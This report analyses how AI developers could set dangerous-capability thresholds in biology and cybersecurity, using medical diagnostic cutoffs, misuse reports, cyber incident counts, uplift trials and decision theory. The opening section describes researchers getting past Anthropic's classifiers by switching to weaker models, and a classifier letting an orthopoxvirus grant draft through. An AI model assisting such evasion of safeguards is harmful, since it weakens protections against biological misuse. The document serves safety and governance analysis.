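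In another case, a researcher planned bird flu experiments over several weeks and thousands of messages. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that their help was limited and mostly clerical. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. It also allowed most of the work in two projects on toxins, because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons of catastrophic potential.

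These cases are good evidence that skilled researchers want frontier models enough to evade controls, and that safeguards affect which model they use. They are poor evidence of harm, because the people involved are working scientists and Anthropic does not assert that they meant to hurt anyone. Anthropic also presents the cases as its most notable ones, so they don't show how common misuse is. A sweep of 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions comes closer to a count, finding roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But it could not cover users Anthropic had not identified, or people using other companies' models.

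The bird flu case would also distort a comparison of test scores with misuse. Filters had pushed the researcher toward two of the least capable models, so the case pairs those models with some of the most worrying work. Including patients who are already on treatment distorts medical research in a similar way. Someone whose drugs have lowered their HbA1c to 6% may still have eye damage from earlier years, which would make 6% look more dangerous than it is.

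Misuse reports can nevertheless show whether a threshold is written for the right group of users. OpenAI's High threshold in biology and the classifier Anthropic used in these cases both concern novices, but all five cases involved trained scientists. Anthropic concluded that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted. It could reach this conclusion without knowing at what score a model becomes dangerous.

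### Counts of cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common enough to count, and several governments reported a rise in autumn 2026. The best numbers come from Japan, where companies must report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives the regulator's preliminary figures for unauthorised access, and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) adds a figure for September. The daily rates below are calculated from their totals.

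| Period | Incidents reported | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The rate rose fivefold between September and early October. However, the table includes all unauthorised access, whether or not AI was involved, and Nippon.com reports only that AI tools are thought to have helped in many cases. The figures also exclude financial and telecommunications firms.

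Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has described a rise in AI-assisted attacks, but press accounts give no figure for it. On November 3, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI was uncovering large numbers of vulnerabilities but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks that exploited them. Three weeks later, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. By then it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

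On December 5, the FBI warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks on the US government. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the campaigns had been under way since at least October and that the FBI did not identify the agencies targeted or the people responsible. The US cybersecurity agency CISA spoke of "numerous" attacks. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of press coverage, notes that the FBI gave no count of incidents.

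### Whether the counts could anchor a cyber threshold

DETECT-2 had an HbA1c result and an eye photograph for each person. An equivalent study of AI would need a test score and a measure of harm for each model, but the Japanese figures give one measure of harm for the whole country. Plotting monthly incidents against the best cyber score of any model then available would give seven points for April to October 2026, and anything else that grew in those months would fit them equally well. One candidate is ARTEX, a free tool released in July that lets AI agents carry out much of a cyberattack.

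Investigators also struggle to tell which model was used in an attack. The NCSC attributed the rise to tools such as ARTEX "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to a company's models. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no record with its developer, and someone who buys resold access appears under another customer's name. Even the user may not know which model they are using. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers.

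Timing is a poor substitute for this information. The British rise began in the month OpenAI released Astra, but the NCSC wrote that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The rise seems to owe more to faster, cheaper attacks than to the discovery of unknown flaws, which OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns. A cutoff on a very hard hacking test might therefore miss the kind of harm that governments have started to see.

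The incident counts also omit the number of attempts, so they can't show whether attackers are trying more often or succeeding more often. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month and 2% succeed, which gives 20 incidents. If AI makes attempts so easy that attackers make 10,000 a month, the same success rate gives 200 incidents. A model that raised the success rate to 20% while attempts stayed at 1,000 would also give 200. The first change calls for limits on large-scale use, and the second for safeguards on advanced skills. The count can also rise without any more attacks, for instance if publicity leads companies to check their systems, or if one attack on a cloud provider leads many of its customers to file separate reports.

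Safeguards distort the cyber record much as they did in the bird flu case. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest model classes, Fable and Mythos. All the cyber operations it described used its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. That could be because the filters on the stronger models worked, attackers did not need those models, or Anthropic failed to detect the misuse. The lack of detected activity is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the company removed the filters.

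Evidence of harm also arrives late. The Japanese deadline runs from discovery, and a company may discover a theft long after it happened. British officials took until late November to report a rise that had begun in September. ThreatRoundup notes that the FBI's first alert about ARTEX, on November 13, dated malicious use back to at least August. A developer deciding whether to release a model would receive such evidence months later, possibly after releasing the next one. The reports also depend on what defenders can see. The NCSC says that today's tools are noisy and easy to detect, and that this may change. If attackers switched to quieter tools, the count could fall while the harm grew.

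Developers have better information than governments on some of these points. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The number of bans depends heavily on how hard the company looks, and an account can break the rules without hurting anyone. But a developer knows which of its models each account used, which filters were active and how many accounts it had in total. It could report how many accounts per million it had linked to a real victim for each model. If several developers did this with the same definitions, outsiders could start to compare harm with test scores.

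For now, the counts are more useful for checking a cutoff than for choosing one. If investigators showed that a model below the cutoff had been essential to a severe attack, its developer would know the cutoff was too high for that kind of attack. The Japanese breaches mostly caused far less harm than OpenAI's policy addresses. Of the 830 incidents in early October, 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people each, and the harm was loss of personal data.

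### Why doctors could wait

In 1979, doctors set the fasting glucose limit for diagnosing diabetes at 140 mg/dL, and in 1997 they lowered it to 126. Some people with results between the two limits probably went untreated during those 18 years and were harmed as a result. But the damage built up slowly, doctors could still treat many of these people later, and each patient's illness affected few others. Meanwhile, researchers gathered the data for a better limit.

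A large biological attack could kill thousands of people before anyone had learned from it. If the attackers had used a model that anyone can download, its developer could not take it back. A study like the Japanese one would also need many such attacks, and nobody would accept them for the sake of a more accurate cutoff. The Japanese study had 52 cases of retinopathy and still located the limit only roughly.

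The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose each public model has the same chance p of contributing to a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of seeing none in n model-years is then (1 − p) to the power of n. This stays above 5% until p reaches roughly 3/n, so a clean record rules out only risks larger than that. For example, 30 models in public use for two years make 60 model-years, so a clean record is compatible with a risk of almost 5% per model per year. Showing that the risk is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe. Real models provide even less evidence, because they resemble each other and the same few attackers may be choosing among them.

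### Intermediate outcomes

An intermediate outcome is an event on the way to the final harm that happens often enough to study. In DETECT-2, that event was retinopathy, which researchers could detect in eye photographs without waiting for people to go blind. They could rely on it because doctors had watched the disease progress in many patients and knew that moderate damage often leads to blindness. AI developers need events linked as strongly to catastrophe, but so far they have to argue for that link without having observed it.

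Developers could record how far each weapons project progressed and which model it used, to see whether projects get further with stronger models. When Anthropic investigated a team in Russia that was developing a swarm of armed drones, it rated the maturity of the team's systems by technology readiness level, a scale that runs from a basic idea to a system proven in use. The team had reached simulations and trials on real circuit boards. A group in Yemen had used Claude to write guidance software and had test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Comparisons between projects would have to allow for the skills and equipment that the groups already had, and for bans that cut projects short.

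For cyberattacks, investigators could measure how long an intrusion takes. Anthropic describes an attacker who went from one stolen developer token, a kind of digital key, to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. This is closer to harm than any benchmark score, since the victim was real. But the figure alone doesn't show how much the AI contributed, because skilled human attackers can also be fast. Measuring the AI's contribution would require comparable intrusions without AI.

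Some other measures are easier to collect but harder to interpret. The number of newly found software flaws is rising quickly. NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month. Attackers can use such flaws, but patches close them, so a high count may reflect better defence. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and November. This count reflects how far the tool had spread, but it includes panels belonging to researchers and to teams testing their own organisation's security.

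The British government has already acted on an intermediate result. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that two AI models could solve its hardest practice network, which had no deliberately planted flaw. On December 1 the NCSC responded by publishing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk and reduce what they expose to the internet. A practice network is still a test, but solving one requires a model to complete a whole attack, not just answer separate questions about hacking. The advice is also easy to follow and useful even if the danger turns out to be smaller than it seems. Withholding a model because of a misleading result would be a much more serious mistake, so that decision would need stronger evidence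 that success on the practice network carries over to well-defended systems.

In biology, the natural intermediate outcome is success at practical laboratory work, such as whether a novice with access to a model can grow and handle a harmless virus. Developers can't learn this by monitoring their platforms, because they see users' conversations but rarely their laboratory work. They have to run their own experiments, comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

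## Evidence from controlled trials

In an uplift trial, researchers recruit volunteers, give a randomly chosen half access to a model, and set everyone the same task. The task is a proxy that resembles some part of an attack but is safe to attempt, such as drafting a plan or growing cells. The gap between the two groups' results is the uplift. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or persistent than people who don't, and would then do better even if the model were useless.

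In its trials, Anthropic compares the model with the most easily accessible alternative, the internet, so the control group has a web browser but no AI.

Medical trials can test a decision threshold directly. For example, doctors have randomly assigned patients to receive blood transfusions at a higher or lower haemoglobin level and compared survival rates. Dangerous capability thresholds can't be tested this way, because nobody can run the world under different safeguard rules and compare the harm. An uplift trial randomises only access to the model and measures only performance on a proxy task, so someone still has to decide how much uplift is dangerous.

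### Ratios and differences

If volunteers score 25% on a task without a model and 63% with it, the uplift is about 2.5 times as a ratio, or 38 percentage points as a difference. If scores on a harder task rise from 5% to 12.6%, the ratio is the same, but the difference is only 7.6 points. A cutoff of twice the control group's score would flag the model on both tasks, while a cutoff of 20 points would flag it only on the first.

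The difference is usually more informative than the ratio for judging harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in those from shark attacks. If the percentages above were attackers' chances of success, a hundred attempts would bring 38 extra successes in the first case and about 8 in the second. But the ratio may carry over better from the trial to real projects. If real projects succeed 1% of the time without AI, it is hard to believe that a model would add 38 percentage points, but it might multiply the chance by 2.5.

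The ratio also depends on how hard the task is. If the control group averages 25%, a perfect score gives a ratio of only 4, but if it averages 5%, the ratio can reach 20. Testers who pick an easier task therefore limit the uplift they can find.

### Anthropic's cutoffs for Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic measured dangerous uplift from Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in a controlled trial, described in the system card released with the models. Groups of 8 to 10 people, hired through two contractors, had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

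The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

Anthropic had set two cutoffs. Its threat analysis indicated that an uplift of 5 times or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk, and that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. Results in between don't clearly fit either category. The system card doesn't show how Anthropic derived these numbers or how much risk it regards as acceptable. Anthropic acknowledges that a written plan is a much weaker proxy than a real project, which also takes hands-on skill, materials and persistence. It still kept a similar cutoff for the written task, to be conservative when ruling out danger.

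If "raw uplift" means the difference between average scores, no model could have reached the upper cutoff on either measure in this trial, however dangerous it was. The control group averaged 25%, so even a perfect plan would have given a ratio of 4 and a difference of 0.75. The cutoff would have been attainable on both measures only if the control group had averaged 20% or less. The lower cutoff was attainable, at a score of 70%.

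The trial was also too small to show whether Opus 4 was above or below that lower cutoff of 2.8. Anthropic reports the two averages as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13% without defining the ± figures. If they are standard deviations among participants, and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for the ratio is 1.75 to 3.6, which includes the cutoff. If they are already 95% intervals, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4, which also includes it.

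A plan's score is also not its chance of success. All participants, with or without Claude, made errors that the graders counted as critical. If a project has five steps that must all go right, and people get each step right 25% of the time alone and 63% of the time with a model, their chances of finishing are about 0.1% (0.25^5) and 10% (0.63^5). An uplift of 2.5 on each step becomes an uplift of 100 for the whole project. If instead one step needs a manual skill that the model can't teach, the real uplift could be close to 1. Applying the cutoffs to written plans is conservative only in the second case. Anthropic says it is not sure how uplift in an evaluation translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model.

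Opus 4's result of 2.53 times was below the limit that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged it too close to rule out danger. Experts who had questioned the model also reported substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. Anthropic released Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards as a precaution, and Sonnet 4 without them.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps people with practical laboratory work. Researchers at Active Site, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, without a teacher or written instructions. Their five tasks together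 modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned the groups.

The preregistered main outcome was the number of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people without AI completed the tasks, even a ratio of 2.62 would mean a small absolute increase. A standard interval for the absolute difference, calculated from the same counts, runs from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7.

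With only nine successes, the trial could detect only a very large ratio between the groups' success rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group. Hong and colleagues therefore also looked at partial progress. On growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

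The volunteers' chats suggest why the gain was modest. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong materials for a task that required analysing DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

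The whole interval for a typical task lies below 2.8, Anthropic's lower cutoff, so these models would have passed. But a real attacker might have more time than the volunteers, who had 156 hours. Anthropic's policy at the time assumed attackers with funding and up to a year, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). The AI group was ahead at nearly every step, so with more time it might have finished more projects.

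### Novices at the computer

Novices gain far more from AI models on tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices who had AI models with novices limited to the internet, on several sets of biology questions and coding problems. Some participants had a background in science and programming and others in the humanities, according to Scale AI's *LLM Novice Uplift*. Accuracy was about 5% for novices limited to the internet and over 17% for those with AI, who also outscored trained experts on several of the tests.

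The paper describes the first group as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, a third way to express uplift. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 5% accuracy corresponds to odds of 1 to 19 and 17% to about 1 to 5. Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points, or by a factor of about 3.5. Comparing 4.16 with a cutoff meant for ratios of accuracy would therefore overstate the uplift.

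The average also hides large variation between tasks. On one coding task, the mean score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. On a set of long virology problems, people with AI scored 0.534 and people without it scored 0.582, a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Trial and task | Without the model | With the model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, written plan, Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 2.5 | 38 points |
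| Hong and colleagues, three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1.4 points |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 13.5 points |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, all tests | about 5% | over 17% | about 3.5 | about 12 points |

A cutoff of 2.8 times would flag the models in the last row and clear those in the two laboratory rows. An uplift cutoff therefore means little unless the developer also specifies the task. The laboratory results probably deserve more weight for a threshold about making weapons, because the main barrier in biology for untrained people is often skill rather than knowledge, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Someone who already has the skill might gain more from a model that supplies the knowledge.

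Anthropic has since run trials with trained biologists, including a virology uplift trial that tested Claude Opus 4.5 against the next level of the company's policy. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctoral-level training averaged 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet. The gain of 27 points is large, but the ratio is only 1.7. With such a capable control group, it could not have exceeded 2.7, so a ratio cutoff chosen for novices would be useless here.

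### How quickly the results age

The results of a laboratory trial will usually be about models that their developers have already replaced. The Los Alamos researchers note that such studies can take months to plan and run, and Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session. As of December 2026, the models in the laboratory trial are at least fifteen months old, those in the computer trial are at least nine months old, and Claude Opus 4 is about a year and a half old.

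Trials are also rare. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, lists one only for Anthropic. (It leaves out an earlier trial by OpenAI.)

Age matters more for a reassuring result than for an alarming one. A more capable successor will probably help novices at least as much as the model tested, so it may be dangerous even if the trial found little help. Developers can extend a reassuring result to a new model by giving it the same automated test as the models in the laboratory trial. If it scores no higher, it is unlikely to help novices much more than they did. By that standard, the trial's result no longer applies to the leading models, since GPT-5.6 Sol has clearly outscored o3, one of the best models of mid-2025, on SecureBio's virology test.

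### The baselines in published thresholds

None of the main biological thresholds includes a numerical level of uplift. The Frontier Model Forum observes that its members' policies use the terms "significant," "meaningful" or "material" uplift, which leaves developers to judge how much uplift qualifies and makes their thresholds hard to compare. The policies also differ in which users they consider and what baseline they use to measure uplift.

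| Threshold | Who receives help | To do what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated |
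| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Develop and deploy new weapons that could match or exceed the harm of COVID-19 | For example, only the best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons depends on whether a model can replace a scarce expert. It applies to a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, but would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. For non-novel weapons, the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy used the online resources of 2023 as its baseline.

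All of the stated baselines are fixed, but they aren't equivalent. OpenAI's and Google's are close, since people in 2021 had little generative AI to use. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons includes more help from AI, because the best models of 2023 included GPT-4. In OpenAI's trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts with only the internet, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither gain was statistically significant. On that evidence, the choice between 2021 and 2023 matters a little for experts and hardly at all for students, though the trial may have been too small to detect a moderate effect.

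A fixed baseline, such as the internet of 2021, is hard to test because volunteers in 2026 search a web that has new tutorials and a lot of AI-written text, and many have already learned from chatbots. Hong and colleagues blocked AI models on both the devices and the network, yet four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI to study. If any of this helps the control group, the trial understates uplift over the official baseline.

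### How a moving baseline hides growth

Other developers have compared their models with whatever is available now. In May 2025, Amazon's threshold referred to uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's 2025 policy counted current open-weight models, which anyone can download, among the alternatives.

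Giving the control group access to public models can greatly reduce the uplift a trial measures. If public models had raised the control group in the Opus 4 trial from 25% to 60%, the 63% with Claude would have been an uplift of 1.05 times instead of 2.5, or 3 points instead of 38, even though the people with Claude would have been just as capable of planning an attack.

Small gains between models can add up even when no single gain looks alarming. In the invented series below, each new model raises novices' scores by 26% over its predecessor.

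| Model | Novices' score | Ratio to no AI (25%) | Ratio to the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 31.5% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Second | 39.7% | 1.59 | 1.26 |
| Third | 50.0% | 2.00 | 1.26 |
| Fourth | 63.0% | 2.52 | 1.26 |
| Fifth | 79.4% | 3.18 | 1.26 |

The fifth model passes a cutoff of 2.8 when the baseline is fixed, but no model passes it when each is compared with the one before. Anthropic's real figures show the same effect on a smaller scale. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 1.53 times in the planning trial. If the control groups were alike, Opus 4's uplift was about 1.65 times over Sonnet 3.7, compared with 2.53 over the control group, and Sonnet 4's uplift over Sonnet 3.7 was 1.11.

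In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether a pre-AI or post-AI baseline applies. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen worry that if developers shift to post-AI baselines, each model may look only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it gets too high.

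How fast total risk can grow depends on how the developer states the limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. A limit stated as a ratio does allow exponential growth. If each release may add 10% to the current risk, 24 releases can multiply it by almost 10. If each release may add only a fixed amount, the total grows linearly, which is slower but still has no upper bound. A limit measured from a fixed baseline caps the total, as long as it counts what attackers could do with all available models together.

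Anthropic's "creative biology" questions had no clear passing score, so it treated a result on a par with Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence that a new model was not dangerous. Opus 4 averaged 0.45, compared with 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic did not consider this strong evidence, because such comparisons can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes mask the crossing of important thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the same image for the whole industry, where developers variously compare their models with human performance, the past, their own previous model or competitors' models.

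### The case for a current baseline

A current baseline measures what one release changes. Suppose attackers can already download a model that brings novices to 60%, and a developer is deciding whether to release one that brings them to 63%. Withholding the new model would prevent only the 3-point increase. A comparison with the 2021 baseline of 25% would attribute all 38 points to the release, although the developer's decision cannot affect 35 of them.

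*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) builds on this reasoning. It recommends the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring when an open model exceeds the best closed ones, and lighter measures when it is well below them. This directs effort to the releases that could make the most difference. The framework also acknowledges that a comparison on release day doesn't establish how much harm an open model could cause later.

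According to the Frontier Model Forum, a fixed baseline year prevents "shifting goalposts" and can reveal a growing danger that society needs to respond to, but it may prove too inflexible as the surrounding risks change. By 2030, for example, every new model might exceed a threshold measured against 2021, so the threshold would no longer help distinguish between models.

Other industries also use moving baselines. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. That standard becomes stricter as trains become safer, whereas a standard that compares new AI models with public ones becomes looser as the public models become more capable of helping attackers.

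A current baseline can also leave a risk out of every developer's assessment. Suppose two developers each offer a model that raises novices' scores to 60%, when novices without AI score 25%. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because attackers would use the other. If both withdrew, novices' scores would fall by 35 points. The developers' argument is much weaker when the alternative is a service whose owner could add filters at any time, and strongest when it is a downloaded model that nobody can recall. Even then, as Williams and colleagues point out, attackers may be able to do more with two models of slightly different abilities than with either alone.

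A trial could compare three groups: one with no AI, one with the best models that attackers can already use freely, and one with the new model. Comparing the new model with no AI would show whether novices have become dangerous, and comparing it with existing models would show how much of that depends on this release. The second comparison needs far more people. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 13 points, a handful of people per group is enough to detect a difference of 38 points, but detecting a difference of 3 points takes almost 300 per group. A developer that compared its model with existing ones using ten people per group would probably find no significant uplift, even if all the models were dangerous.

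## Decision theory and risk models

A test score or an uplift trial can provide evidence about whether a model is dangerous, but that evidence is rarely conclusive, and the developer still has to decide on safeguards. Doctors face the same problem when they are unsure whether a patient has a disease and the treatment has risks. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable the disease must be before treatment becomes the better choice. Their threshold depends only on the harm of treating a patient who doesn't have the disease and the harm of not treating one who does.

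### The treatment threshold

In the AI version, the disease is a dangerous capability and the treatment is a set of safeguards. Let C_FP be the loss from restricting a harmless model (a false alarm) and C_FN the loss from leaving a dangerous one unrestricted (a miss), each compared with making the right decision. If safeguards would have prevented only half the harm from a dangerous model, only that half counts toward C_FN.

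Suppose the developer believes that the model is dangerous with probability q. If it applies safeguards, it wastes C_FP whenever the model is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − q) × C_FP. Without safeguards, the expected cost is q × C_FN. Safeguards are the better choice when q × C_FN is larger than (1 − q) × C_FP, which is the same as

q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If failing to restrict a dangerous model is as bad as restricting a harmless one, the threshold for restricting a model is a 50% probability that it is dangerous. If the first mistake is 1,000 times as bad as the second, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, and the developer should restrict even a model that is 99.5% likely to be harmless.

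Developers already act without proof that a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025 OpenAI said it did not have definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its High threshold in biology, but it treated the model as High anyway and called this a precaution (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). The formula shows how much precaution is justified under a given view of the losses.

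### How strong the evidence must be

The treatment threshold applies to the probability after testing. To find out what the test itself has to show, let π be the probability that the model is dangerous before anyone looks at the result. The likelihood ratio of a result is the chance of getting it from a dangerous model divided by the chance of getting it from a harmless one. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of danger after the test are the odds before it, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Safeguards are then worthwhile when

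likelihood ratio > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π)/π

The table applies this to a miss that costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Probability of danger before testing (π) | Likelihood ratio above which safeguards are worthwhile | What the test has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | Strong evidence of safety, or else safeguards apply |
| 0.1% | 1 | Any evidence in either direction decides |
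| 0.01% | 10 | Strong evidence of danger, or else no safeguards |

People who disagree about whether developers should have to prove a model safe or critics should have to prove it dangerous may therefore just disagree about π, the costs, or both. When π is small, the required ratio is roughly 1/(π × cost ratio), so a tenfold error in either π or the cost ratio changes it tenfold.

An ordinary test may be too weak to change the decision. The invented test in the first section has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so a score above its cutoff has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05 = 18, and a score below it has a ratio of 0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.105. If π is 1%, even a score below the cutoff isn't reassuring enough, because 0.105 is slightly more than the required 0.099. If π is 0.001%, the required ratio is 100, so even a score above the cutoff isn't alarming enough. This test can change the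 decision only if π is between about 0.006% and 0.94%. Pauker and Kassirer described similar limits for medical tests in 1980. Below the lower limit, a doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper limit, the doctor should treat without testing.

### Working backward from tolerated harm

The treatment threshold requires a probability that the model is "dangerous", which assumes that a model is either dangerous or not. For uplift, which is a matter of degree, a developer can instead start from how much added risk it will tolerate.

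Suppose attackers make N attempts a year and each succeeds with probability p without the model. The expected number of successes is N × p. If the model multiplies the chance of success by U, the number rises to N × p × U, an increase of N × p × (U − 1). When the tolerated increase is T, the largest acceptable uplift is

U = 1 + T/(N × p)

Suppose T is 0.001, or one additional success per thousand years, and p is 0.001. With two attempts a year, the largest acceptable uplift is 1 + 0.001/0.002 = 1.5. With one attempt every five years (N = 0.2), it is 1 + 0.001/0.0002 = 6. The trial of novices in the laboratory put the uplift on a typical task between 0.74 and 2.62. That range would be acceptable with one attempt every five years, but the trial would be inconclusive with two attempts a year, because the range includes values both below and above 1.5.

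A model may also encourage more people to try. If it multiplies the number of attempts by V, the limit applies to U × V instead of U alone:

| Attempts a year without the model | Largest uplift in success if attempts stay the same | Largest uplift in success if attempts double |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | None: the added attempts alone exceed the limit |
| 0.2 | 6 | 3 |

Uplift trials don't measure V, so a result below the limit is reassuring only if the model attracts few new attackers. If the model also makes each successful attack more harmful, the developer has to add a third factor and state T as an amount of harm.

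The ratio does not work for attacks that nobody attempts today. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The baseline is zero, so any multiple of it is also zero. A developer therefore has to estimate from scratch how many attempts people would make with AI and how likely those attempts would be to succeed.

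### Choosing the tolerated risk

T is a risk threshold, the amount of risk a company will accept. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that companies choose it before setting capability thresholds. The company then builds a risk model, which traces the pathways from a capability to harm, and uses it to find the capability at which the risk would exceed T. That becomes the capability threshold. Under their proposal, the company still bases most release decisions on capability thresholds.

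Fixing the limit first makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. It also lets the company express biological and cyber risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and check that it treats them alike. But the company then has a reason to produce low risk estimates instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor estimate each stage of an attack, which would make it harder for any one of them to steer the total. They want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. A company with good grounds to distrust its risk estimates could reasonably keep a capability threshold even if those estimates counted against it.

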